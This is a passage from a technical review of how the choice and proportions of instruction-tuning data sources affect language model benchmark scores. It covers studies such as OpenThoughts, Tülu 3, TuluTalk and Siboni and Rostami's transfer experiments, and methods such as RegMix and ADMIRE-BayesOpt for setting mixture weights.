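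The choice of questions within a source also matters. For mathematics, selecting questions at random gave an average score of 35.2, while selecting those that got the longest responses from a smaller model gave 41.9. That 6.7-point gain is larger than the difference between using two code sources and using sixteen.

Guha and colleagues also varied the number of different questions. They filled the 31,600 examples either with one answer per question or with 16 answers to each of about a sixteenth as many questions. Using 16 answers raised the average score from 39.8 to 41.3 in code and from 35.0 to 36.2 in science, but lowered it from 41.7 to 40.1 in mathematics. (The code figures are for data with duplicate questions left in.) So using far fewer different questions made little difference when the answers varied. This helped the researchers because a small source can run out of questions long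 before a corpus reaches a million examples.

The final corpus of 1.2 million examples covers three subjects, with only one or two sources for each: 850,000 examples in mathematics from one source, 250,000 in code from two, and 100,000 in science from two.

### What the tests leave out

Guha and colleagues used the same eight tests to rank the sources and to score the mixtures, so "good" here means good for those tests. All three code tests use programming contest problems or similar ones. Contest questions did well, while database queries, web interfaces and real software engineering problems did badly. A company building an assistant for web developers might want a different ranking.

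The science ranking has a similar bias. One of the two science tests, JEEBench, uses the entrance exam for India's engineering institutes, which covers physics, chemistry and mathematics but not biology. Biology questions from Stack Exchange could be excellent training for a medical assistant and still rank near the bottom.

The researchers partly guarded against this by keeping four tests aside until the end. On three of them, two mathematics contests and a set of newer coding problems, their final model, OpenThinker3-7B, scored 15 to 18 points higher than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had tuned on R1's outputs. On multiple-choice questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a collection of expert questions from many fields, it scored 10.2 and DeepSeek's model scored 12.4, but all the models did poorly on that test, so the difference means little. The held-out results show that the corpus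 was useful beyond the original eight tests, but the researchers did not use them to compare two sources with sixteen. Three of the four held-out tests also measure the same kinds of skill as the original eight.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model also reduced the need for broad data. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could presumably already hold a conversation, summarise a letter or decline a request, so the new examples didn't have to teach those skills. The eight tests didn't measure whether the model kept them. A developer who starts from a base model still has to teach these skills.

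There are signs that choosing training examples for mathematics performance alone can hurt other skills. *NebulaExp-8B* (2026) describes training on the top or bottom 100,000 mathematics examples, ranked by length and other measures. Long examples were better for mathematics, but short ones better preserved scores on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows explicit instructions.

In *SUPERNOVA*, Suvarna, Phan and colleagues (2026) suggest that tuning on mathematics and code can weaken general reasoning. Two models tuned this way, one of them an OpenThinker model, improved by more than 50% on a mathematics contest but did up to 8% worse than their base models on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. That benchmark has 23 kinds of reasoning problem, many of which have little to do with mathematics or code.

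### A repeat with reinforcement learning

Suvarna and colleagues also repeated the mixing experiment using reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, separately on each of 83 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions. The model writes its own attempts and gets a reward when the final answer is right. It has no supervised responses to imitate, so the result depends on the questions and the answer key.

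They measured how often the model solved a problem from a small version of BIG-Bench Extra Hard at least once in eight tries. Training on the best task gave a score of 21.5%, training on the worst gave 13.9%, and several tasks lowered the model's original score. Neither a task's resemblance to the benchmark nor its difficulty predicted its value well, so resemblance to the tests may not fully explain the OpenThoughts ranking.

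The researchers then built mixtures in two ways. In one they took the tasks with the best overall scores. In the other they took the best tasks for each of the 23 kinds of problem and combined them, removing duplicates:

| Tasks taken from each ranking | Best overall | Best for each kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
| 4 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| 8 | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| 16 | 18.3 | 20.2 |

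The two columns count different things, so although two is the best number in both, the match does not necessarily confirm OpenThoughts. Choosing two tasks for each of 23 kinds of problem can give up to 46 tasks, and the final corpus that the researchers built this way has 31. Their best result therefore came from about 31 sources, each among the two best for at least one kind of problem.

The 31-task corpus leads the best two tasks overall by only 1.1 points, and the scores vary too irregularly to support much confidence in a gap that small. Still, a corpus with 31 tasks at least kept up with one with two when the researchers had a specific reason to include each task. Scores also improved on tests they had not used for selection. The average on four of these was 64.6, compared with 53.5 before training and 61.2 after training on Nemotron-CrossThink, an existing dataset meant to cover many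 fields.

This isn't a fully independent replication, since three of the five researchers had also worked on OpenThoughts. So had the lead researcher on *HoneyBee* (Bansal, Sachan and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that reason about images. In *HoneyBee*, the choice of source changed average accuracy by up to 4%, far less than the gap among code sources in OpenThoughts. Adding reasoning problems without images brought substantial gains, which suggests a different kind of data can help even when the target skill is narrow.

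### Joining two general-purpose mixtures

Developers of general assistants still tend to prefer breadth, as Chang and colleagues did with the 17 datasets in Rufus-Air. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment closer to that situation, using two large open corpora that were already mixtures and 14 benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense and instruction following as well as mathematics and code.

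The first corpus was the one for Tülu 3. About 95% of its examples are single exchanges, and more than a third are mathematics. The second was SmolTalk, which its developers made for small chat models. About 70% of its examples have several turns, and around 30% involve editing, creative writing, brainstorming or advice. Each seems to supply what the other lacks, so joining them should be a good case for variety. These are the average scores after tuning two base models:

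| Tuning data | Examples | Llama 3.1 8B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 939,000 | 50.32 | 35.16 |
| SmolTalk | 1.04 million | 51.38 | 35.49 |
| Both, joined whole | 1.98 million | 50.74 | 35.73 |
| TuluTalk, a selection from both | 808,000 | 51.62 | 35.89 |

Joining the two corpora helped the smaller model slightly and left the larger one worse than SmolTalk alone. Every run went through its data twice, so models trained on the joined corpus also got about twice as much training. The joined corpus gave the best scores on grade-school mathematics, where Llama reached 77.0% compared with 74.8% on SmolTalk alone, but lower scores on reasoning and common sense. The amount of data a source adds may generally be a poor guide to its effect. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) reports that the number of supervised tokens did not predict how strongly sources affected one another.

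To make TuluTalk, Djuhera and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B label each example's task type and rate its instruction. They also scored the responses. At first they kept only examples with excellent instructions and high-scoring responses. In a trial on a tenth of the data, this reduced information-seeking questions to 12% of examples, compared with 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk. A Llama model trained on this selection scored lower on coding than one trained on SmolTalk. The researchers then relaxed the thresholds for the task types that had lost the most examples. This added 3,000 examples back to the trial set of 80,000, and the Llama model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 48.8% to 51.2%.

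Even the improved trial blend scored below SmolTalk, averaging 48.55 on Llama against 48.88 for a slightly larger SmolTalk sample. The full-size blend, TuluTalk, did better. Djuhera and colleagues tested it on five base models, and each time it beat the better of its two source datasets by 0.23 to 0.49 points. None of these margins is convincing alone, but a lead on all five models makes a small real advantage likely. The saving in computation is clearer, as tuning Llama took 38 GPU-hours with TuluTalk and 49 with SmolTalk.

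TuluTalk keeps material from both mixtures and removes the examples that a model judged to be weak. The researchers had to restore some variety after the first round of filtering. A developer could follow the same procedure with two sources or fifty, so TuluTalk doesn't really show that a few sources beat many.

LIMA illustrates how omitting one kind of data can weaken a model. Its 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and in 10 live conversations the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues then added 30 conversations to the training data and tuned the base model again. The new model failed on only 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. The test was small and the researchers graded the replies themselves, but the improvement is large enough to take seriously.

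The researchers wrote 10 of the 30 conversations and adapted the other 20 from comment threads on Stack Exchange, which had already supplied 400 of LIMA's examples. The additions therefore barely changed the number of sources, although they gave the model practice at conversation, which its earlier tuning had not included.

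## When training on one source helps or hurts another skill

Adding a source to a mixture can change skills that have little to do with it, an effect called transfer. Transfer can be positive, as when training on code makes a model better at conversation, or negative, as when training on conversations makes it worse at arithmetic. A developer who tests only the skill that a source is supposed to teach will usually see a gain but miss any effects on other skills.

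### Twelve datasets, one at a time

The twelve datasets that Wang, Ivison and colleagues compared before building Tülu had very different side effects. These are LLaMA 13B's scores after tuning on each one, with the base model in the first row and the Tülu mixture in the last:

| Tuning data | Knowledge (MMLU) | Grade-school maths | Mixed reasoning (BBH) | Questions in 11 languages (TyDi QA) | Code | Chat win rate |
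|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| CoT (tasks with written-out reasoning) | 44.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 47.8 | 23.7 | 6.0 |
| Flan V2 | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| Dolly | 45.6 | 18.0 | 28.4 | 46.5 | 31.0 | 13.7 |
| Open Assistant | 43.3 | 15.0 | 39.6 | 33.4 | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | 30.4 | 11.0 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
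| Unnatural Instructions | 46.4 | 8.0 | 33.7 | 40.9 | 23.9 | 8.4 |
| Alpaca | 45.0 | 9.5 | 36.6 | 31.1 | 29.9 | 21.9 |
| Code-Alpaca | 42.5 | 13.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 | 34.2 | 15.8 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| Baize | 43.7 | 10.0 | 38.7 | 33.6 | 28.7 | 21.9 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Tülu mixture (seven sets) | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

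As one would expect, training on written-out reasoning helped most with mathematics, Flan V2 with exam-style knowledge questions, and ShareGPT's real conversations with chat. Code-Alpaca improved coding, but GPT4-Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, improved it more. The mixture had the best average, although it scored highest on only two of the six tests.

The losses are harder to explain. Half of the datasets lowered the mathematics score, and eight lowered the score on TyDi QA. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suggest that the model lost its ability to reason in steps, or to use languages other than English, because the tuning data contained little of either. Self-Instruct lowered all five scores reported for the base model. They attribute this to poor answers from GPT-3.

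Some of these losses may come from a change in how the model answers rather than from forgetting. TyDi QA gives the model a passage and measures how closely its answer overlaps with a reference answer, so a model that has learned to answer in full paragraphs can lose points even when it is right. GPT4-Alpaca, ShareGPT and Open Assistant have the longest responses of the twelve datasets, and models trained on them all did badly on TyDi QA. The four datasets that improved the score have the longest prompts, often with a passage to read. Similarly, a model whose score fell from 39.3 to 4.5 on BBH, where many questions are multiple choice, seems more likely to have stopped answering in the expected form than to have lost its ability to reason.

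Transfer also depends on how much the base model can already do. Tuning on the Tülu mixture raised the MMLU score by 13.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA but by only 0.5 for the 65-billion-parameter version, and the larger model's BBH score fell by 3.7.

### What else is in the mixture

A source that does damage alone may do none in a mixture. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Instruction Mixing for Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, took 20,000 examples each from Alpaca, CodeAlpaca and P3, the collection of academic tasks in templates, and tuned Llama 2 on every combination. GPT-4 graded the chat answers, and the code score is the percentage of HumanEval problems that the model solved at the first attempt:

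| Tuning data | Chat, 7B | Code, 7B | Chat, 13B | Code, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.7 | – | 15.4 |
| Alpaca | 60.6 | 13.5 | 64.0 | 15.1 |
| CodeAlpaca | 57.4 | 16.2 | 62.4 | 17.9 |
| P3 | 45.8 | 4.6 | 47.8 | 0.3 |
| Alpaca + CodeAlpaca | 61.2 | 17.5 | 65.6 | 17.1 |
| Alpaca + P3 | 58.2 | 13.8 | 61.0 | 8.3 |
| CodeAlpaca + P3 | 54.2 | 16.8 | 58.2 | 18.2 |
| All three | 59.6 | 16.0 | 61.4 | 20.2 |

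Training on P3 alone nearly eliminated the larger model's ability to write code. Adding CodeAlpaca prevented this loss, and the larger model did best at code with all three sources. Probably P3 had taught the model to answer everything in a few words, and some examples of longer answers were enough to correct that. But adding P3 lowered the chat score in every combination, by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

Adding code to Alpaca, on the other hand, raised the chat score by 0.6 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Evidence is mixed on whether code at the tuning stage improves general reasoning, though many developers believe that code teaches it. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, added code to the tuning data of a Chinese model with 2.6 billion parameters. The model got better at code, slightly better at legal questions, and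 slightly worse at science questions and analogies. Its logic score rose from 36.4% to 40.9%, but those percentages fit a test of 22 questions, so the gain is probably one question. Code in pretraining helped more consistently.

### A little data and a lot

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning Data*, asked whether transfer changes with the amount of data. They tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on school mathematics problems with worked solutions, on Code Alpaca, on ShareGPT, and on all three together. They did this with all of the data and with 1/4, 1/16, 1/64 and 1/256 of it.

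With 1/256 of the data, mixing generally helped, though not for code on the 7-billion-parameter model. At that size, Code Alpaca contributes fewer than 80 examples, so a model has barely begun to learn how to answer requests, which conversations or mathematics can help teach. For the smallest model, mixing began to hurt somewhere between 1/64 and 1/16 of the data. With all of the data, the mixture did worse than the single source in eight of nine comparisons, all except code on the 13-billion-parameter model.

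The mixed model was always trained on as many examples of each skill as the specialised model, plus the data from the other two sources. Its losses at full size therefore can't come from having fewer relevant examples.

Dong and colleagues then tested whether the proportions were the cause. They kept one part of the mixture fixed and varied how much of the rest they used, from 1/256 to all of it. Chat scores hardly changed with the amount of mathematics and code, nor did mathematics scores with the amount of ShareGPT. Mathematics scores rose with the amount of mathematics data in almost the same way whether the mixture had all of ShareGPT or 1/64 of it, so they depended on the number of relevant examples rather than the ratio.

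The code score, by contrast, fluctuated as the amount of ShareGPT changed. The researchers suspected the cause was ShareGPT's own code, which is in a different style. To check, they removed every ShareGPT conversation that an automatic tagger had linked to code or mathematics, cutting the set from 86,000 to 63,000. This reduced the conflicts at full size and kept the benefits at small sizes. The result supports their explanation, but removing about a quarter of ShareGPT also leaves less data to interfere with the other sources. If they are right, two sources may interfere because they are alike, so choosing sources that resemble the target may create conflicts.

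Their remedy, dual-stage mixed fine-tuning, changes the order of training. The model first trains on all the mathematics and code. It then trains on all of ShareGPT together with a small sample of the mathematics and code, in most of their tests 1/256, as a reminder. The table compares this with simpler schedules, with chat scored out of 10 by GPT-4:

| Training | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B | Chat, 7B | Maths, 33B | Code, 33B | Chat, 33B |
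|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the data for that skill | 49.1 | 18.4 | 5.88 | 57.9 | 26.8 | 6.63 |
| Everything mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then maths, then chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and maths, then chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| Dual-stage | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

When training ended with chat data alone, the small model lost about a third of its mathematics score. The reminder recovered more than half of that loss, and nearly all of the largest model's loss. The improvement in code is less certain, since 2.4 points on HumanEval is four problems out of 164. A small model intended mainly for mathematics would still do better if trained on all the data mixed together. With larger reminders, up to a quarter of the specialised data, mathematics and code improved but chat got worse, so the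 best size depends on which skill matters more to the developer.

These are old models, but *A Comprehensive Approach to Instruction Tuning for Qwen2.5* (2025) reports that training in stages also reduced conflicts in a newer one. However, it recommends both keeping 15% of the specialised data in the second stage and strictly separating the stages, so it doesn't settle whether that data should be kept.

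### Do mathematics and code help each other?

The same paper reports that code and mathematics compete almost linearly, while examples of tool use barely interfere with anything. Its figures for the strength of this competition are inconsistent, so only the direction is usable. By contrast, Jung and Jung (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Task Mixture Effects in Small-scale Instruction Tuning*, tested 51 mixtures of five tasks (programming, mathematics, history questions, grammar correction and creative writing) and found that programming and mathematics helped each other, while programming and creative writing interfered. *NebulaExp-8B* reports instead that mathematics and code benefit from opposite kinds of training data.

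The training method also matters. According to *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), models that learned mathematics by supervised fine-tuning often got worse at other tasks, while models that learned it by reinforcement learning mostly improved at those tasks too.

All these results could be correct, because datasets with the same label can contain very different material. A "mathematics" dataset can hold arithmetic word problems with three-line solutions or olympiad problems with thousands of tokens of reasoning, and two "code" datasets can differ just as much. When researchers compare separate datasets, the subject, question type, answer style and teacher all change together, so it is hard to tell which caused the transfer.

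### Eight kinds of question from the same papers

In *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) largely avoided this problem by generating all their sources from the same 110 papers on how the brain controls movement. They used the 88 oldest for training and the 22 newest for testing. GPT-5-mini turned passages into eight types of question. Four had short or fixed answers and involved filling a gap, choosing one option, choosing several options, or matching terms to their meanings. The other four asked for a definition, a causal explanation, an answer combining two pieces of evidence (multi-hop), or a critique of a study's method.

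Suppose a passage says that stimulating one area of the brain helped ten stroke patients reach for objects faster. A definition question could be "What is the stimulation technique?", and a causal question could be "Why does it speed up reaching?" A multi-hop question would need another finding too, perhaps about the nerves that area controls. A critique might have to point out that there was no control group.

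Every run used 6,000 examples split equally among its sources, so a run with six sources took 1,000 from each, and a run with one source took all 6,000 from it. No run included the type of question its model would be tested on. A model tested on multi-hop questions, for example, had trained on none, so any improvement had to come from training on other types.

The study has 751 runs. Of these, 282 measured the effects of the sources in three settings, with 94 mixtures in each: Qwen3-32B on the movement papers, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model on the same papers, and Qwen3-32B on 951 abstracts about cancer immunotherapy. Another 96 repeated the measurement on smaller Qwen3 models. The remaining 373 tested predictions, other ways to choose sources, the order of training, and random variation. All the models were already instruction-tuned, so the results concern adapting a finished assistant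 to a new field, and a base model might respond differently.

For each type of question, the target $T$, Siboni and Rostami fitted a linear model of accuracy:

$$y_T = \mu_T + \sum_S \beta_{S \to T}\, z_S + \varepsilon$$

The variable $z_S$ is 1 if source $S$ is in the mixture and 0 if not, and $\varepsilon$ is the error term. The coefficient $\beta_{S \to T}$ estimates how much accuracy on target $T$ changes when a developer adds $S$ while keeping the total at 6,000 examples.

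They report most results as centred effects, which are the coefficients minus the average coefficient for the target. Suppose sources A, B and C have coefficients of 6, 3 and −3. The average is 2, so the centred effects are +4, +1 and −5. The +4 means that replacing an average source with A raises accuracy by 4 points. A negative centred effect means that a source is worse than average, but adding it can still raise accuracy. If C's coefficient were 0, the average would be 3 and C's centred effect would be −3, even though adding C did no harm.

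These are the five most lopsided pairs on Qwen3-32B, in percentage points:

| Pair | Effect of the first on the second | Effect of the second on the first |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop questions, causal explanations | +10.7 | +2.6 |
| Definitions, multi-hop questions | +5.3 | −1.2 |
| Multi-hop questions, critiques | −3.9 | −9.7 |
| Causal explanations, critiques | +3.1 | −2.4 |
| Definitions, causal explanations | +2.5 | −2.3 |

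Training on definitions helps a model answer multi-hop questions, perhaps because it has to know the terms before it can connect them. However, adding multi-hop questions to the training data made performance on definitions worse in absolute terms, not just relative to adding an average source (the uncentred coefficient is −1.9).

The two directions clearly differed in 14 of the 28 pairs on Qwen3-32B and 13 on Mistral. In three pairs on Qwen3-32B and four on Mistral, one direction was clearly positive and the other clearly negative. The smaller cancer test had no such pair, but it had only a tenth as many questions. Opposite effects within a pair seem to be real but not very common.

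A similarity score is the same in both directions, so it can't represent differences in how two sources affect each other. When Siboni and Rostami chose sources by similarity to the target, they included the target's most harmful source in four of eight cases.

### Why more tasks can seem to help

Early work on instruction tuning found that models trained on more tasks did better on new ones, and many developers concluded that variety itself is useful. Siboni and Rostami prove that such results can't show that variety itself helps if each task may have its own effect.

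The number of sources in a mixture, $d$, is just the sum of the indicators $z_S$. Suppose each extra source brings a bonus $\gamma$ for variety, on top of its own effect. Then

$$\sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma d = \sum_S \beta_S z_S + \gamma \sum_S z_S = \sum_S (\beta_S + \gamma)\, z_S$$

On the right-hand side, each source is better by $\gamma$ and there is no bonus for variety. Both descriptions predict the same accuracy for every mixture, so no number of training runs can distinguish them.

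It is also possible to work out what a researcher measures by plotting accuracy against the number of tasks. In a least-squares fit, the errors are uncorrelated with each $z_S$, and so with their sum $d$. The slope of accuracy on $d$ is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(y, d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)} = \sum_S w_S\, \hat\beta_S, \qquad w_S = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(z_S, d)}{\mathrm{Var}(d)}$$

The covariances sum to $\mathrm{Cov}(d, d)$, which is the variance of $d$, so the weights sum to 1. If every source appears equally often at every size, the weights are equal and the slope is the average of the sources' effects.

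Suppose again that sources A, B and C have effects of 6, 3 and −3 points, and that a model scores 20 without them. Mixtures of one source score 26, 23 and 17, an average of 22. Mixtures of two score 29, 23 and 20, an average of 24. All three together score 26. The best mixture is A and B, and adding C lowers its score by 3 points. A researcher who charted only the averages might still advise using all three sources, because average accuracy rises by 2 points per source, the mean of the three effects.

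The measurements are consistent with this. As the number of sources used to train Qwen3-32B rose from one to six, average accuracy on causal explanations rose from 21.3% to 36.4%, while accuracy on definitions fell from 32.0% to 29.0%. The choice of sources explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on mixtures left out of the fit, compared with 11% for the number of sources alone. The argument also applies to declines, including the one in OpenThoughts, where larger mixtures contained weaker sources.

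Jung and Jung found that one or two tasks worked best with small datasets, and three compatible tasks with larger ones. Siboni and Rostami point out that this needn't mean variety becomes more valuable as data grow, since the average task could become more useful instead. Dong and colleagues found that mixing helped with little data and hurt with a lot, but they added new sources on top of the existing examples, whereas Jung and Jung divided a fixed total among their tasks. Splitting a small total three ways may leave too few examples of any one task, which could explain why the two results seem to conflict.

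### Dropping the source that interferes

Training Qwen3-32B on an equal mixture of all seven available sources raised accuracy on multi-hop questions from 20% to only 22%, and on critiques from 7% to 8%. Siboni and Rostami then kept only the sources with a positive uncentred coefficient for each target. Accuracy on multi-hop questions rose to 34% with gap-filling, definitions, matching and causal explanations, and accuracy on critiques rose to 16% with the sources selected for that target.

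Most of the multi-hop gain came from leaving out critiques. A mixture of the six other sources scored 32.1%, and adding critiques as a seventh lowered the score by 10 points. Adding them also cut each of the other sources from 1,000 examples to 857, but that seems unlikely to account for much of the drop. It is not known why critiques harm multi-hop answers so much.

The researchers recorded their predictions before training the new mixtures, which makes the result more convincing than a pattern found afterwards. Across eight combinations of setting and target, the predicted changes were off by 2.3 points on average, compared with 6.2 for a forecast of no change. Six of the eight new mixtures beat the full one. The other two, both for causal explanations, scored slightly lower, but the differences were small enough to be chance. Selecting mixtures for the target also lowered scores on the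 other question types, by 2.4 points on average.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. A program, not a person, graded each answer, counting it as correct if its text was similar enough to a reference answer, which GPT-5-mini had also written. This method could pass an answer that had the right vocabulary but the wrong conclusion, or fail a correct answer in unusual words. A source might therefore raise scores just by teaching the style of the reference answers. Style did change. When Mistral wrote critiques, 94.4% of its answers had more than one sentence after training on the full mixture, compared with 0.2% after training on the selected one. Among single-sentence answers, the two largest gains, both for multi-hop questions, were almost unchanged, but two others disappeared or reversed. Sentence count alone therefore probably doesn't explain the improvement from 22% to 34%, though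 only human graders could show how much better the answers were.

The pattern of effects was similar across models. Training on critiques lowered multi-hop accuracy by 9 to 12 points, relative to an average source, at all five sizes of Qwen3 and on Mistral. A mixture chosen with the 32-billion-parameter model beat the full mixture in 11 of 12 tests on smaller models. A developer could measure these effects with fairly little compute, because 24 runs, about 22 GPU-hours for the largest model, gave 96% of the benefit of the full set of mixtures.

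It is much less clear that the pattern holds for other data. On the cancer abstracts, the effects correlated only weakly to moderately with those on the movement papers. The abstracts were shorter and there were fewer training and test questions, so the change of subject may not explain the difference. Both corpora are narrow, and a single model generated all the questions. A public mixture of forum threads, code and exams varies in content and style as well as in question type, and nobody has measured comparable effects in one. Even in this study, content varied somewhat between question types, because the passages used for each type only partly overlapped.

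The linear model also leaves out the order of training, which Dong and colleagues had found to matter. Siboni and Rostami trained Qwen3-4B on the same definitions and critiques in both orders. Multi-hop accuracy was 9.6 points higher with definitions last than with critiques last, and 7.8 points higher than with the two shuffled together. They had predicted that ending with the more helpful source would always be better, but this was clearly true only for this pair, out of five tested. In another pair, definitions helped causal explanations more than multiple-answer questions did, but ending with definitions lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 5.5 points.

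## Methods for choosing the proportions

After choosing the sources, a developer must decide how much of each to use. In principle, this is an ordinary optimisation problem in which the developer chooses a proportion $p_s$ for each source $s$ to maximise the tuned model's score.

$$\max_{p}\; F(\hat\theta(p)), \qquad \hat\theta(p) = \arg\min_\theta \sum_s p_s L_s(\theta), \qquad p_s \ge 0, \quad \sum_s p_s = 1$$

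Here $L_s$ is the average loss on source $s$, $\hat\theta(p)$ is the model weights that training reaches with proportions $p$, and $F$ is that model's score on the tests the developer cares about. Developers cannot calculate $F$ for a mixture without first training a model on it.

Even if each source is either used or left out, seven sources give $2^7 - 1 = 127$ mixtures. If proportions can vary in steps of 10%, seven sources give 8,008 mixtures and 17 give more than five million. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that tuning an 8-billion-parameter model once took six hours on 32 GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours. At that rate, testing 127 mixtures would take about 24,000 GPU-hours, and testing 8,008 would take about 1.5 million.

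Results also vary by chance. Lambert and colleagues repeated their training with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score stayed between 59.8 and 60.1 over five runs, but the 70-billion-parameter model's ranged from 70.0 to 72.6 over three. A one-point difference between mixtures on a large model may therefore be due to chance.

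### Choosing by hand

Lambert and colleagues chose the Tülu 3 mixture by trial and error. They first tuned Llama 3.1 on the older Tülu 2 mixture to see which skills were weaker than in other models. They then collected public datasets for those skills or had a model write new ones. For each skill, they tried different mixtures and kept the one that scored best on that skill, ignoring all other tests. This gave them a rough upper limit on the score for each skill.

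Next, they combined these mixtures and tuned a general model. When a skill fell too far below its limit, they added or removed datasets and trained again. They also reduced very large sources, using only 50,000 of the 22 million prompts in OpenMathInstruct 2. They included 24 prompts with hand-written answers ten times each.

The average score of the 8-billion-parameter model rose from 48.3 with the Tülu 2 mixture to 60.1. Much of that gain probably came from new data rather than better proportions. An advantage of working by hand is that people can notice a missing dataset and write it, which a program that only adjusts weights can't do.

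Lambert and colleagues then removed one group of data at a time from the finished mixture:

| Training data | Average of 12 tests | Grade-school maths | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 60.1 | 76.2 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
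| Without the new synthetic "persona" data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without mathematics | 58.2 | 64.1 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Every removal lowered the average by more than the variation between seeds at this size, so each group contributes to the result. But removing a whole group doesn't show whether the mixture has the right amount of it; half as much mathematics, for example, might have done just as well.

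### Fitting a regression to many small runs

One way to automate the search is to train many cheap models on different mixtures and predict the results of the rest. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, did this for pretraining, in four steps:

1. Draw random mixtures and train a small model, called a proxy, on each. They trained 512 proxies with a million parameters each.
2. Fit a regression that predicts a target value, such as the loss on one kind of text, from the proportions.
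3. Use the regression to predict the result for a very large number of new mixtures, and average the 100 best. A million predictions take less than ten seconds.
4. Train the large model on that average mixture.

The simplest regression is linear:

$$y = \omega_0 + \sum_s \omega_s p_s$$

The best mixture under this linear formula is always a single source. If $y$ is a loss, it is the source with the smallest $\omega_s$. RegMix therefore works better with LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and can represent diminishing returns and interactions between sources. Liu and colleagues used both versions to rank 64 mixtures on which they had trained billion-parameter models. The rank correlation with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.97 for LightGBM and 0.88 for the linear version. All 512 proxies together took about 2% of the computation needed for one of the larger models.

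Proxy experiments take somewhat more compute for instruction tuning, because the proxy has to be a pretrained model that can already answer requests, and few very small models do that usefully. Developers use the approach anyway. *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (Song, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at China Telecom tuned models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixtures, fitted smooth curves to the effect of each category of data, and used the curves to set proportions for about four million examples.

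RegMix draws all its mixtures before seeing any results, so it spends many runs on unpromising ones. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *ADMIRE-BayesOpt*, choose each run in light of the previous ones. They fit a Gaussian process, a regression that gives both a predicted score for every mixture and a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. It assumes that similar mixtures get similar scores, so uncertainty grows with distance from the mixtures already tried. The next run goes to the mixture with the highest expected improvement over the best score so far, $y^*$:

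$$\mathrm{EI}(p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; y(p) - y^*)\right]$$

Suppose the best score so far is 60. Mixture A is almost certain to score 60.2, so its expected improvement is 0.2. Mixture B is equally likely to score 58 or 61. Its average is only 59.5, but a 50% chance of gaining one point gives it an expected improvement of 0.5, so the method tests B next. If B scores badly, the only loss is the compute for one run. A second version of the method also chooses the size of the proxy, based on the expected information per unit of compute.

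Chen and colleagues tested their method for choosing proportions by tuning 460 Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of the 17 Tülu 3 datasets, which took 13,119 GPU-hours. They used 256 mixtures for models with half a billion parameters, 128 for 3 billion and 76 for 7 billion. The method found its best mixture twice as fast as RegMix when it used only results from the 7-billion-parameter models, and 19 times as fast when it used only results from the smallest models. Letting the method choose the model size roughly halved the search time again.

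This comparison replayed finished runs. Each method looked up scores and then recommended one of the 76 mixtures already used to train a 7-billion-parameter model. The results show that a careful search needs fewer runs than a random one. They don't show that the winning mixture is close to the best possible mixture of 17 sources, since 76 mixtures cover very few of the possibilities. The choice of mixture also made only a modest difference, as the average scores of all 76 models lay within about three points.

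### Changing the weights during training

Another approach is to start with some set of proportions and adjust them as the model learns. Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DynamixSFT*, treat the sources as a multi-armed bandit, the standard problem of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. Every so often, the program takes a small batch from each source, measures the model's loss on it, makes one temporary training step on that batch and measures the loss again. The source's reward is the relative drop in loss, and $Q_s$ is a running average of its rewards. The program then undoes the step and draws examples with these probabilities:

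$$p_s = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_s^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_s}}{\sum_u p_u^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_u}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

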